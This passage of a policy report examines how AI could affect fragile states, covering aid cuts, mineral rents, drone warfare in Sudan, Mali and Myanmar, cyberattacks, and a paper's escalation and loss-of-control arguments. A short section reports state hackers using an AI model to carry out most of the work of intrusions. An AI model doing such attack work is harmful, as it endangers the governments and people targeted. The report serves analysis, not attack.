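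The speed of the cuts seems to have mattered at least as much as their size. In Graham's data, violence rose most during the initial freeze and faded after about six months, when most surviving projects had resumed. Areas that permanently lost more projects did not become more violent than others. He suggests that the freeze made governments look weak, so armed groups attacked while they could. However, Rohner and colleagues found that battles and attacks on civilians became more frequent over time, so the danger may have lasted longer in some places.

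If AI reduced aid gradually over ten years, the decline might therefore cause much less violence than the American cuts did, though the clinics would still close.

### How AI could change what donors give

Nobody has shown that AI caused any of the recent aid cuts, but it could affect future aid in several ways. In the most hopeful case, AI makes donor countries richer and they give more. In the OECD's comparison, though, donors' economic growth has recently had little relation to changes in their aid.

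| Year | Donors' economic growth | Change in aid |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −4.1% | +4.0% |
| 2021 | +6.3% | +8.1% |
| 2022 | +3.3% | +16.8% |
| 2023 | +1.8% | +1.0% |
| 2024 | +1.8% | −6.1% |
| 2025 | +1.7% | −23.1% |

Political choices affected aid far more than economic growth did in 2020 and 2025. Aid rose in 2020 while donors' economies were shrinking, then fell sharply in 2025 even though they were growing. If donors kept giving the same share of income as in 2025, their economies would have to grow by 30 percent to bring aid back to its 2024 level. AI might eventually cause that much extra growth, but the OECD expects the share to keep falling, from 0.25 percent of income in 2025 to 0.21 percent in 2028. Donors' economies would have to be 19 percent larger just to offset that decline.

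AI could also make each dollar of aid go further, for example by helping to choose who receives cash. The savings are probably modest where most of the money buys goods. If a food programme spends 10 percent of its budget on administration and AI halves that cost, the programme could buy about 6 percent more food, which doesn't come close to making up for a 23 percent cut. The savings would be larger for advice, which software can provide almost free.

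Job losses in rich countries could reduce aid. Hai-Anh Dang, Stephen Knack and Halsey Rogers (2013) found that after a banking crisis, donor countries gave 20 to 25 percent less aid than they otherwise would have. AI might have a different effect, because a banking crisis drains public budgets, while AI could raise tax revenue even as people lose their jobs. But voters who have just lost office jobs may not want to spend money on aid, even if tax revenue is high.

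There is more direct evidence that military spending displaces aid. In February 2025, Britain announced that it would cut aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027 to spend more on defence. The OECD also lists pressure to spend on defence among the reasons for falling aid. If governments come to see AI as an arms race, they will have another reason to move money from aid to defence, although Russia's war in Ukraine has so far been a much more important reason.

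Finally, rich countries might lose interest in poor ones. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* argues that once machines can do the work, rich countries will no longer benefit from foreign workers or cheap imports, so the selfish case for immigration and trade will disappear. The same reasoning could apply to aid. Alberto Alesina and David Dollar found in 2000 that donors favoured former colonies and countries that voted with them at the United Nations, so self-interest affects who receives aid.

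The poorest fragile states never supplied donor countries with many workers or bought many of their exports. Donors have helped Somalia mainly out of compassion and fear of terrorism, piracy and refugees, and AI removes none of these motives. If donors lost interest in foreign labour, that would probably affect aid less than military spending and domestic politics do.

### Rulers who don't need taxpayers

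A government can spend aid and mineral revenue without first persuading its citizens to pay taxes. Political scientists call such income rent, and a government that depends on it a rentier state. A ruler with an oil field needs only to control the field and pay the soldiers who guard it, and doesn't have to offer citizens something in return for their taxes, such as roads, courts or a say in how to spend the money.

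An experiment in the Democratic Republic of Congo supports part of this argument. The provincial government sent property tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods in the large city of Kananga. Jonathan Weigel (2020) found that people in those neighbourhoods were about five percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government. Taxation made citizens more demanding even though most of them still didn't pay. The study did not establish whether the government then treated them better.

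In Somaliland, which broke away from Somalia in 1991, the need for tax revenue may have pushed the government to share power. It got very little aid because no country recognised it, so its leaders needed taxes from the port of Berbera. Nicholas Eubank (2012) argues that merchants and clans used this need to win a share of power, and that the bargaining helped create a fairly peaceful and democratic government. This is only one case, and Somaliland also had strong clan elders who could settle disputes.

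The wider evidence on whether resource wealth harms countries is disputed. Richard Auty coined the term "resource curse" in 1993 for the idea that countries rich in minerals tend to do worse in the long run. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil or minerals to make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that oil did begin to hinder democracy in the 1970s, when governments took over the industry from foreign companies and kept the profits. If they are right, the harm to democracy depends on who collects the oil profits.

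Aid differs from oil revenue because donors can attach conditions to it and pay clinics directly. Losing aid might still force some rulers to bargain with taxpayers, as in Somaliland, but that would take years. So far, researchers have found more violence after the 2025 cuts and no improvement in government.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend the rentier argument to AI in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They assume that AI will eventually do most valuable work more cheaply than people can. That assumption has become much more plausible since they wrote, at least for desk work, but it could take decades longer to come true in a fragile state where most people farm or trade informally than in a rich country.

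Drago and Laine then argue that income will go to whoever owns the AI and the chips, robots, electricity and raw materials it needs. Governments could live on this income instead of taxing wages. That is a real possibility for the United States or China, but most fragile states own no leading AI companies and few data centres, so their governments would have little AI income.

The next premise is that governments and companies invest in people mainly because it pays. On this view, governments build schools because educated workers produce more and pay more tax, so they would spend less on schools if workers produced nothing of value. This is partly true, but democracies also support pensioners and severely disabled people who will never work, largely because these people or their relatives vote.

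Foreign aid is a useful test of this premise, because donors collect no taxes from the people they help and those people can't vote in donors' elections. Donors still gave $174.3 billion in 2025, so powerful governments do help people they don't need. But this was only 0.26 percent of their national income, and they cut aid by almost a quarter in a single year. Both the willingness to give and the size and instability of the aid are relevant to anyone who expects to depend on a government that doesn't need them.

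Drago and Laine conclude that ordinary people would lose their bargaining power along with their economic value. Workers whom nobody needs can't gain much by striking. People in many fragile states would lose less bargaining power than Swedes would, because their governments already collect little or no income tax from most of them and have never depended much on their skills. The intelligence curse would make rich countries more like rentier states, which many fragile states already resemble.

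### Minerals for data centres

Some fragile states could still earn more from AI by selling materials used in data centres. Data centres need copper for wiring and cooling, and the Democratic Republic of Congo mines more than three million tonnes of it a year, second only to Chile. In 2025 the research company BloombergNEF expected data centres to use an average of about 400,000 tonnes a year over the following decade. This is only about 1.5 percent of world consumption, but opening a new mine often takes more than ten years, so even modest extra demand can raise prices.

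Each $1,000 per tonne increase in the copper price would add over $3 billion a year to the value of Congo's copper. If the government collected a tenth of that, it would get about $300 million a year. The OECD's projections imply that Congo's health aid from individual donor countries will be about $180 million lower in 2026 than in 2024. AI demand could therefore give the government more than enough money to replace the lost health aid.

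It may not do so, because donors sent their money to clinics, while mineral revenue goes to the treasury, where ministers can spend it on the army or steal it. Some of it never reaches the treasury. In 2024 the M23 rebels captured the mines at Rubaya in eastern Congo, which produce coltan, an ore containing tantalum, a metal used in electronics. United Nations experts estimated that the rebels were collecting at least $800,000 a month in taxes there.

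Automation could make the problem worse. *We may miss the sweatshops* warns that if robots do the mining, a government will need only the legal authority to sell permits, and anyone who seizes power in a coup will collect all the money. This scenario is extreme, because hundreds of thousands of Congolese still dig for minerals by hand and would cost little to employ. But part of the danger already exists, since large industrial mines need few workers for the revenue they produce.

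### Why rents did not ruin Botswana

Botswana shows that a government can depend on mineral revenue without ruining its institutions. It was one of the world's poorest countries at independence in 1966, and prospectors found a huge diamond deposit the next year. Diamonds came to provide most of its exports and a large share of public revenue. The government spent much of the money on schools, clinics and roads and held regular elections, and the economy was among the fastest-growing in the world for three decades.

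Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson (2003) attribute Botswana's good use of its diamond revenue largely to institutions that existed before the diamonds were found. Tswana chiefs had long had to listen to criticism at public assemblies, and British rule did little to change this. The country's leaders also owned cattle, so they had their own reasons to want secure property and good roads. Congo had a brutal colonial government and then decades of dictatorship, so Botswana is weak evidence that Congo would use an AI-driven mineral boom well.

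A country with a violent past can still protect some of its revenue. Timor-Leste became independent in 2002 after a long and bloody Indonesian occupation. It saved much of its oil and gas income in a public fund invested abroad. Several governments have since lost elections and left office peacefully. But governments have often withdrawn more from the fund than the sustainable level set in its rules, and the country has built few other industries.

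Botswana is losing the diamond income that made it rich, partly because laboratories can now grow the stones cheaply. Its economy shrank in 2024, and voters removed the party that had governed since independence. The president conceded defeat within days. His successor took over a government short of money just as the United States was cutting its health aid. In August 2025 he declared a public health emergency because hospitals were running out of medicine.

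## AI in civil wars and the spread of disorder

A government that runs short of money may lose control of its territory as well as the ability to run its hospitals. In 1919 the sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the organisation that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of force within a territory. Many fragile states have never had that monopoly on the ground, because rebels and militias control whole districts. But until recently only their governments had aircraft. Cheap drones have ended that advantage in several countries, and AI could make the drones harder to stop.

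Some researchers fear that civil wars fought with AI could help start a war between great powers, while others expect most of the harm to stay in the countries at war and their neighbours.

### Sudan

Both sides in Sudan's civil war, the army and the RSF, use drones heavily. allAfrica's *UN Report Details Deadly Civilian Impact of Surge in Drone Strikes* (2026) reports that the UN human rights office confirmed over 2,230 civilian deaths between January and October 2026, and that drones caused more than 1,630 of them. In 2023, drones and air strikes together killed 1,418 civilians across Africa, up from 149 in 2020, according to figures in ADF Magazine.

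Other causes have killed far more people in Sudan than drones have. Estimates of all deaths since the war began in April 2023 range from over 150,000 (Bernacchi, *Drone Strikes Killed More Than 1,630 Civilians in Sudan*, 2026) to over 200,000 (AFP, *Drones behind nearly 75% of civilian deaths this year in Sudan war*, 2026). The UN's count of drone deaths includes only those it could confirm, but even ten times that number would be a small part of either total.

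Drones do much of their harm indirectly. In the first half of 2026, the UN documented at least 39 drone strikes on markets and 16 on health facilities. Then, in just over two weeks starting on 20 October, 29 strikes that the UN attributes to the RSF hit electricity and fuel sites in 11 states. Millions of people far from the fighting lost power, and hospitals had to interrupt dialysis and surgery.

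Drones also suit a force that is struggling on the ground, because it can use them to cut power to cities it can't capture. Al-Monitor's *RSF turns to drones, new fronts as Sudan battlefield pressure grows* (2026) interprets the RSF's attacks partly as a sign of limited supply lines and difficulty advancing beyond its strongholds.

It is often hard to prove who launched a drone. In November 2026 a rights group accused Sudan's army of killing eight civilians in a vehicle, and a military source denied it, according to Xinhua's *14 civilians killed in 2 drone attacks in W. Sudan* (2026). The same month, a Sudanese army source told reporters that drones that struck Khartoum had come from Ethiopia, according to Al-Monitor's *Drone strikes hit homes, UN building in Sudan's capital* (2026). Whether or not that is true, drones let a foreign government join a civil war without sending soldiers who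 might be captured.

### The Sahel and Myanmar

Rebels have gained the most from drones in Mali. The al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM first used a drone as a weapon there in September 2023, when it dropped two bombs on a rival militia, but neither exploded. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports that JNIM had carried out 187 drone attacks by mid-November 2026, mostly with machines that cost a few hundred dollars. Including attacks by Tuareg-led separatists, the total was 235 across four countries.

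In April 2026, JNIM and the separatists attacked together, seized several towns and killed Mali's defence minister. In September, JNIM drones hit an army drone base at Sévaré, according to allAfrica's *Les jihadistes remettent la pression aux Fama et leurs alliés* (2026).

The government and its Russian allies responded to the April offensive with many more air strikes. Lewis (2026), in *Russia’s Africa Corps deploys new drone in Mali as strikes increase*, reports that weekly air strikes rose from just under seven before the offensive to nearly 16 afterwards, and weekly deaths from them rose from just under 25 to over 60. Deaths per strike hardly changed, so the extra deaths came from more frequent strikes.

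JNIM has averaged about five drone attacks a month since its first, far fewer than the roughly 70 air strikes a month that the government side now carries out in Mali alone. But the rebels started with no air power, and the army now has to protect every airfield and fuel depot.

In Myanmar, rebels gained an early advantage from drones and then lost much of it. Groups resisting the 2021 coup armed commercial drones, which helped an alliance of ethnic armies capture large areas from October 2023. The army then bought Chinese drones and jamming equipment, while China restricted exports that the rebels relied on. In October 2025 the army needed about three weeks to retake Kyaukme, a town that rebels had spent months capturing the year before. Drones were only part of the reason for the army's recovery, since it also had jets and thousands of new conscripts, and China was pressing some of the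 rebels to stop fighting.

### How much of this is AI?

Most armed drones in civil wars probably use little AI. In a typical rebel attack, a pilot watches live video from the drone and steers it by radio. Other drones fly to coordinates that someone enters before launch, which requires only ordinary automation.

| Function | What the software does | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Little, since a pilot steers | Rebel attacks in Mali |
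| Target recognition | Follows a target in the last moments of flight | Russian Lancet drones in Ukraine |
| Sorting footage | Flags possible targets for people to check | Ukraine's Avengers system, about 12,000 a week |
| Coordination | Divides a strike among several drones after a person picks the target | Ukraine |

The Lancet drone is the weapon in the Sahel most likely to use AI. Kempkey and colleagues report that Lancets contain Nvidia computers for recognising targets, and Russian forces now use Lancets in Mali. It is not publicly known whether target recognition is switched on there.

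UN experts reported that in Libya in 2020, Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which can attack without a link to an operator, had "hunted down" retreating fighters. Many newspapers called this the first attack by an autonomous weapon, but the UN report didn't establish that the drones had chosen their own targets or that they had killed anyone.

AI could soon matter much more because it weakens one of the cheapest defences against drones, jamming their radio links. Suppose rebels send 100 drones costing $500 each against a base, and jamming stops 80 of them. Each hit costs the rebels $2,500. If AI adds $200 to the price of each drone but lets 60 get through, each hit costs less than $1,200. A government that had caught up with the rebels by buying jammers, as Myanmar's did, could quickly fall behind again.

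### Which side gains

Some experts think drones favour rebels, while others think they change little. Allen argues in *Lessons from Africa’s Drone Wars* that easier access to drones has given armed groups an advantage over African governments. The Modern War Institute's *Drones Aren’t the Solution to Africa’s Security Crises* argues that drones have not greatly shifted the balance for African militaries, and allAfrica's *Africa's Drone Wars Are Growing* says in the rest of its title that "they rarely deliver victory".

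These views are compatible, because drones add little for a government that already had helicopters but let a rebel group strike places it could never reach before. In February 2026 the M23 rebels used a drone to attack the airport at Kisangani, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, according to NANHRI, a network of African human rights institutions.

Drones help rebels fight but not govern. A drone can destroy a power station, but it can't run one, collect taxes or settle a land dispute. Drones add to their owner's despotic power but hardly at all to its infrastructural power. Cheap drones therefore make it easier to break a state's monopoly of force but no easier to build a new one. The most likely result is longer wars, though this kind of fighting is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect on how long wars last.

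A government with enough aircraft and troops could still gain from AI that sorts through footage. Even Mali's army has had successes, such as a drone strike in June 2026 that killed a senior JNIM figure (Hessoun, *Du MUJAO au JNIM*, 2026). But according to one analysis that Lewis describes, the rise in civilian deaths from Russian strikes is likely to help the rebels recruit, which could cancel out such gains.

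### Cyberattacks on governments with few defenders

Hackers can disrupt a weak government without entering its territory. Several fragile states have had serious incidents:

- **Malawi, 2024:** The government stopped issuing passports for weeks, and the president told parliament that hackers were demanding a ransom.
- **Uganda, 2024:** Thieves took about $17 million from the central bank. The first reports blamed foreign hackers, but prosecutors later charged finance ministry officials.
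- **Somalia, 2025:** Intruders broke into the online visa system and may have obtained the personal data of at least 35,000 applicants.

There is no public evidence that AI played a part in any of these. Ordinary criminals and corrupt insiders can already do great damage where a ministry has only a few technicians.

Ukraine has the clearest case involving AI. In July 2025, its cyber response team reported malware that queried an open-weight model while running, and linked it with moderate confidence to Russian military hackers. The hackers were trying to steal documents from officials, and AI seems to have done little that ordinary software could not. A much more damaging attack in December 2023, with no known use of AI, cut off service at Ukraine's largest mobile operator, which had about 24 million customers.

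In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its model against about 30 organisations, including government agencies. The model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. If AI lets one skilled team attack many more targets, the team may start attacking poor governments that were not worth its time before.

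The poorest states have some protection from cyberattacks because they have put so little online. A ministry that keeps its records on paper can't lose them to a hacker. But this protection shrinks as governments adopt digital registers and payments, which they also need to benefit from AI. Most Somali adults use mobile money, so an attack that stopped the payment network for a week could leave many families unable to buy food.

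AI can also help defenders by finding software faults before criminals do, but someone still has to install the fixes. A bank in London may do this within hours, while an understaffed ministry could take months, so the same improvement in AI could make the bank safer and the ministry less safe.

### Refugees and neighbours

Civil wars affect other countries, mostly nearby ones. The UN refugee agency counted 123 million displaced people at the end of 2024, and about 60 percent of them were still in their own country. Of the refugees who had fled abroad, 67 percent were living in a neighbouring country.

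Sudan fits this pattern. The war has driven more than 13 million people from their homes, and around four million had crossed a border by mid-2025. More than 800,000 of them had gone to Chad, a poor country of about 20 million people. Relative to population, that is like nearly 14 million people arriving in the United States.

The evidence that refugees spread war has weakened. Idean Salehyan and Kristian Gleditsch (2006) found that countries that took in refugees from their neighbours were more likely to have a civil war. Yang-Yang Zhou and Andrew Shaver (2021) looked at where refugees lived within each country and found no sign that they made conflict more likely there. Refugees and war may arrive together because both come from the same unstable neighbour.

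Neighbours also lose trade and investment. Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler (2004) estimated that a civil war lowers growth by about 2.2 percentage points a year in the country at war and by 0.9 in each neighbour. On those figures, three neighbours with economies the same size as that country's would together lose more output than it does. The estimate for neighbours is less certain because the war's effect is hard to separate from that of bad harvests and falling export prices, which often hit a whole region at once.

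### Does war itself spread?

Civil wars cluster geographically, partly because poor and badly governed countries do. Halvard Buhaug and Kristian Gleditsch (2008) found that this explains much of the clustering but not all of it. A civil war in a neighboring country also raises the risk, especially when the war is separatist and the same ethnic group lives on both sides of the border.

The conflict in Mali has spread in this way for over a decade. Tuareg fighters returned to Mali with weapons after Libya's government fell in 2011, and jihadist violence later moved into Burkina Faso and Niger. Garofalo (2026), in *JNIM*, sees early signs of spillover towards coastal West Africa. Benin, which left the OECD's list of fragile contexts in 2025, lost 54 soldiers in jihadist attacks that April.

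Contagion of this kind has a limit. In an invented example, a civil war lasts eight years and raises the yearly risk of a new war from 2 to 3 percent in each of four neighbouring countries. On average, it causes 0.01 × 4 × 8 = 0.32 extra wars. Those wars can spread too, but each round adds fewer than the last, and the whole chain adds about 0.47 wars.

If cheap drones and travelling trainers doubled the extra risk, each war would cause an average of 0.64 others, and the whole chain would add about 1.8 wars, almost four times as many as without the doubling. A region can therefore amplify a shock even if every country in it responds in proportion. However, no one knows the true rates or whether drones have raised them.

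Drone skills spread from one conflict to another. A spokesman for Mali's separatists told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that Ukrainians had given the group a 30-day drone course in 2023. Ukraine's government denies supporting armed groups in the Sahel. UN experts reported in 2025 that Islamic State had sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to teach drone skills to its West African branches.

### The case for worrying about great-power war

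Kempkey and colleagues argue that such wars could endanger the whole world. Most research on AI and war concentrates on conflict between great powers, on the assumption that civil wars, proxy wars and rebellions matter far less as sources of global catastrophe. In their August 2026 paper they test that assumption with three hypotheses, which are that more of these smaller conflicts would:

- make a war between great powers more likely;
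- increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism;
- increase the expected harm from humans losing control of advanced AI.

They conclude that the usual assumption has little support in the cases of great-power war and terrorism, and that loss of control needs more research. They don't claim that smaller conflicts are as dangerous as great-power rivalry.

Sudan is one of their examples of how a civil war might draw in great powers. At least six foreign states give material support to one side or the other, and Kempkey and colleagues write that a Russian naval base at Port Sudan would put Russian and American ships close together in the Red Sea. But the newspaper article they cite describes a base that Sudan had offered, not one that Russia was using. The most active outside powers in the war, such as Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, are also regional powers rather than great ones.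 (The Emirates deny arming the RSF.)

Disorder can also spread by a slower route, when states change patrons. In the Sahel, military governments in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger expelled French forces and turned to Russia. Kempkey and colleagues argue that such changes raise tension because rivals may test whether the new patron will defend its client. Cheap drones could make these changes more frequent, since a new patron would need fewer soldiers to be useful.

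A third route is weapons testing. Armies try out AI in smaller wars, rivals see what works, and an arms race speeds up. Kempkey and colleagues regard the first part of this as almost certain but consider it an open question whether a faster arms race makes great-power war more likely.

### The escalation formula

For wars that draw great powers in directly, Kempkey and colleagues multiply four quantities:

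W = N × I × E × (1 − D)

N is the yearly number of smaller conflicts that could plausibly draw in great powers, I is the chance that those powers join on opposing sides, E is the chance that this leads to a direct confrontation, and D is the chance that diplomacy defuses it. The paper calls the result, W, a probability, but if N is a yearly number, W is the expected number of great-power wars a year.

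The paper doesn't put numbers into the formula. All those in this table are invented.

| Case | N | I | E | 1 − D | W | One war every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 30% | 10% | 5% | 0.0030 | 333 years |
| Diplomacy fails twice as often | 2 | 30% | 10% | 10% | 0.0060 | 167 years |
| AI raises I, E and 1 − D by half | 2 | 45% | 15% | 7.5% | 0.0101 | 99 years |
| AI raises I and E but improves diplomacy | 2 | 45% | 15% | 1% | 0.0014 | 741 years |

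In the third case, three moderate changes more than triple the risk. In the fourth, better diplomacy outweighs everything else, and the risk falls to less than half its starting level. Lowering D from 95 to 90 percent doubles the risk, so the risk depends heavily on whether AI helps or hinders communication in a crisis. Kempkey and colleagues think it will probably hinder, by filling crises with false information and leaving leaders less time to decide, but they acknowledge that better early warning could offset or reverse this.

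The formula is too sensitive to use for forecasting. If I, E and 1 − D could each be three times higher or lower than their starting values, the result ranges from one war every 12 years to one every 9,000. The quantities are also linked. A higher I may bring a lower E, because great powers often use proxies so that they can deny involvement and avoid fighting each other.

A separate formula covers the slower routes to great-power war, through changes of patron and arms races. It multiplies the existing risk of war by an "instability effect". An effect of 1.1, for example, would raise a yearly risk of 0.5 percent to 0.55 percent. Kempkey and colleagues expect the effect to be above 1 but don't estimate its size.

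### What the Cold War record shows

Dozens of proxy wars during the Cold War never led to direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues respond to this objection by arguing that the danger was high but leaders managed it, sometimes narrowly. Those leaders had hours to make decisions, well-tested channels of communication, and proxies who didn't always do as they were told. AI-enabled conflict could weaken all of these protections.

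Some of the paper's evidence supports that reply only weakly. American early-warning systems had 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, but there is no reason to think that proxy wars caused them. These false alarms show that nuclear rivalry was dangerous in itself. The paper also cites a finding that great powers' promises to defend an ally failed to prevent escalation in 41.4 percent of 58 cases. Attacks on allies are much more common than wars between great powers, so 41.4 percent would be far too high a value for E.

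However, the Cold War record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If each of 40 proxy wars had a 2 percent chance of escalating, there would still be a 45 percent chance that none did. The two superpowers also avoided war only with each other. Chinese and American soldiers fought in Korea for almost three years, so if China counted as a great power in 1950, the Korean War was a proxy war that escalated.

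Another weakness is that Kempkey and colleagues estimate whether risks will rise or fall, but not by how much. When they call an increase "likely", they mean that the risk will probably rise, possibly by very little. They acknowledge that the expected increase from proxy wars may be small. Without estimates of size, they cannot show that smaller conflicts deserve a large share of the attention that great-power rivalry now gets.

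Finally, every route in the paper depends on capable AI reaching the people fighting these wars. Open-weight models make it fairly easy for them to get the software. But the rebels in Mali owe their success mainly to cheap hardware and trained pilots, and Kempkey and colleagues themselves note that human skill, not AI, has spread from war zones so far.

Russia and Ukraine have carried their war from Europe into Mali and Libya. Ukraine sank a Russian warship in a Libyan port in November 2026, and Ukrainian nationals reportedly trained Mali's separatists to fight Russian soldiers. For fragile states, a foreign war spreading onto their territory may be a more realistic danger than starting a great-power war themselves.

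### Terrorism and loss of control

Kempkey and colleagues model the risk of terrorism as the rate of attempted attacks, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm if it does. They think training in war zones is highly likely to raise the chance of success as AI advances, but unlikely to produce more attempts, because it gives people skills rather than motives. They also expect AI to help people who have no contact with a war zone plan attacks.

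There is good evidence that skills spread, but the link to catastrophe is weak. One study found that at most one in nine Western jihadists who fought abroad later joined a plot at home, though plots with returning fighters were more likely to kill. Such attacks usually kill dozens of people at worst, far fewer than the thousands or millions that "catastrophic" implies. Groups like JNIM also rely on local people for recruits and money, and would lose much of that support if they killed on an enormous scale.

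The hypothesis about loss of control is the most speculative, as Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge, and they don't give it a formula. They suggest that governments at war may adopt unreliable AI too quickly, let it replace missing officials, and be slow to notice when it goes wrong. Fragile states in long wars would be the most tempted to adopt it. But commanders dislike weapons that behave unpredictably, so war could make some of them more cautious.

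### The case that the harm stays local

Disorder has rarely spread around the world, which is the strongest reason to doubt that it will. The collapse of Somalia's government in 1991 has had dreadful consequences for Somalis and serious ones for Kenya and Ethiopia, but most other countries have faced only piracy, some terrorism and a modest number of refugees. Wars in Congo, which drew in armies from several African countries around 2000, killed enormous numbers of people but did not lead to fighting between great powers. According to figures in the paper by Kempkey and colleagues, 98 percent of deaths from terrorism happen in countries in conflict.

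Disorder in fragile states sometimes harms countries far away. Al-Qaeda planned the attacks of 11 September 2001 from Afghanistan. From late 2023, Yemen's Houthi movement used drones and missiles against ships in the Red Sea, and trade through the Suez Canal fell by about half within months. Few armed groups can match the Houthis' Iranian weapons and position beside one of the world's busiest shipping routes. But cheaper and more capable drones will reduce armed groups' need for a sponsor like Iran.

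Kempkey and colleagues could also reply that a catastrophe would be so large that even a tiny chance of it matters. If a great-power war killed 100 million people, an invented figure, the starting point in the table would imply an average of 300,000 deaths a year, more than the whole war in Sudan has killed so far on either estimate. The low end of the range would imply about 11,000. AI would be responsible only for the deaths it added, and nobody can say how many that would be. The deaths in Sudan have already happened, and almost all of the dead were Sudanese.

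## What national and international policy could change

No fragile state can decide how quickly AI advances, but policy can make a shock smaller, slow it down or cushion the people it hits. Policy can also help a country gain more from AI. The table gives rough costs for the invented country described earlier. That country has 20 million people and $3.6 billion in tax revenue, and it loses 20,000 outsourcing jobs and $200 million a year in hard currency.

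| Measure | Effect | Who acts | Cost | Could a fragile government do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New export industries | Smaller shock | Government, investors, development banks | Varies widely | Slowly, and mainly in peaceful areas |
| Reserve worth two years of the lost currency | Slower shock | Finance ministry and central bank | $400 million | Only if politicians leave it alone |
| Half pay for six months for the 20,000 workers | Cushion | Government or employers | $30 million | Yes, if employers keep records |
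| $14 a month for six months for the poorest tenth | Cushion | Government, donors, aid agencies | $168 million | Usually with outside help |
| Speech recordings for AI in one local language | Larger gains | Broadcasters, universities, donors | About $100,000 | Yes |

### Depending on more than one industry

A country can make a shock smaller by depending less on the work AI threatens. In the earlier example of a country that amplifies shocks, splitting one large shock into two smaller ones cut the loss by a third. A country that moved half its call-centre business into dried fruit could reduce its loss by a similar proportion, even if both industries eventually failed, as long as they failed in different years. Moving into freelance translation would help much less, because AI threatens translation and call-centre work at the same time.

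New industries need roads, power and peace, which the weakest governments are least able to provide. But these governments can at least avoid taxing labour more heavily than automation. The World Bank reports that companies in the United States pay less than 5 percent tax on automation equipment and software, but have paid about 25 percent on the labour that does the same tasks. Copying this would be a mistake for a country with millions of people looking for work, though it would matter less where few employers pay payroll tax.

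### The World Bank's plan for fragile states

In its strategy for 2026 to 2030, the World Bank puts jobs at the centre of its work in fragile states, where it expects more than 257 million young people to enter the workforce by 2035. It plans to invest in infrastructure and skills, support business reforms and attract private money, focusing particularly on small domestic firms. Supporting firms that sell to local customers is sensible when AI threatens export work, although these firms earn little hard currency.

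The World Bank expects emerging markets as a whole to create about 420 million jobs in the next decade for 1.2 billion young people. If fragile states matched that ratio, about 90 million of their 257 million young people would find a job.

Under *A WBG Strategy for Engaging in FCV Settings (2026-2030)* (2026), the World Bank will also adjust its funding according to whether a government is committed to reforms that address the causes of conflict, or whether someone else can deliver the help. Where these conditions are missing, it will "remain engaged but be more selective". This should waste less money, but people with the worst governments may get less help with a shock they did nothing to cause.

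To prevent crises, Bank staff will combine public forecasts with country teams' judgement and adjust projects before fighting starts. The Bank intends to use AI in these forecasts. Several of its targets concern its own procedures, such as the share of country reviews that consider conflict risk. A team could meet those targets without preventing a war or creating a job, so the development results the Bank also promises to report will be more informative.

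### Reserves

A reserve can spread the loss of an industry over several years, which limits the total damage in a country that amplifies shocks, but it can't replace an industry that never comes back.

Chile and Nigeria both saved resource revenue before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009 Chile withdrew about $9 billion from its copper fund to support its economy. Nigeria had about $20 billion in an oil account, but it had a weak legal basis and state governors kept demanding their share. By 2023 the account held less than $1 million.

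The invented country would need 11 years to build its $400 million reserve if it saved 1 percent of its tax revenue each year. A government already in debt distress would probably do better to repay expensive loans first and rely on emergency lending from the IMF.

### Should developers hold back risky models?

AI developers, and the governments of the countries where they work, have far more power to slow a shock than any fragile state does. Some people think they rarely need to use it, because society can adapt:

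1. Once a leading model can do something dangerous, cheaper models that anyone can download will soon be able to do it too.
2. Restrictions can delay this but not prevent it.
3. Societies can use the delay to prepare, for example by fixing software and improving their defences against disease.
4. Developers may therefore release somewhat risky models if societies are preparing fast enough.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) contains much of the case for the first three steps, but it presents adaptation as an addition to limits on AI, not a replacement for them.

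The fourth step doesn't account for countries that can't prepare as quickly. Suppose a leading company builds a model that is very good at hacking, and an open-weight model matches it eight months later. A London bank that needs six months to fix its systems is ready in time, but an understaffed ministry that needs two years is exposed for 16 months. Abungu and colleagues argue that weak institutions and recurring wars make poorer countries especially vulnerable to highly capable AI. Some defences, such as software fixes, are easy to share between countries, although someone still has to install them, but hospitals and competent officials are much harder to copy.

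However, restricting open-weight models could hurt the same countries. The World Bank names cheap open-source tools as one reason AI has been fairly easy to adopt in developing countries. These tools also make governments less dependent on foreign suppliers. The share of notable new models that are open has already fallen steadily since 2020. American restrictions also wouldn't bind the Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models.

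How much people would lose from a delay depends on the model. Farm advisers and tutors already work with older models, so most farmers and pupils would lose little if a much stronger one were held back for a year. Patients might lose more, because better models make fewer medical mistakes. In the hacking example, another six months' delay would cut the ministry's exposure from 16 months to 10, but only if the ministry had already started work.

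Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of the models they release openly. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained without material on dangerous biology stayed weak in that area even after extensive attempts to retrain them, while their other abilities hardly suffered. Leaving out knowledge of hacking would be harder, because hacking uses the same skills as ordinary programming. Still, for most fragile states, open models without the most dangerous knowledge would be better than either unrestricted release or a general ban.

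### Insurance and cash

Three out of four people in low-income countries would receive no benefits if they lost their jobs, according to the World Bank. Their governments spend 1.6 percent of output on social protection, compared with 6.4 percent in upper-middle-income countries.

Most benefits in poorer countries depend on having a formal job, so people who lose their jobs lose their benefits too. Rwanda avoided this problem with EjoHeza, a voluntary savings scheme set up in 2017. Members save by phone, pay in whatever they can afford, and keep the same account when they change jobs. The government covers the running costs, and the scheme reached three million savers within five years. But a 25-year-old who has saved a few dollars a month can't live on that for long after a layoff.

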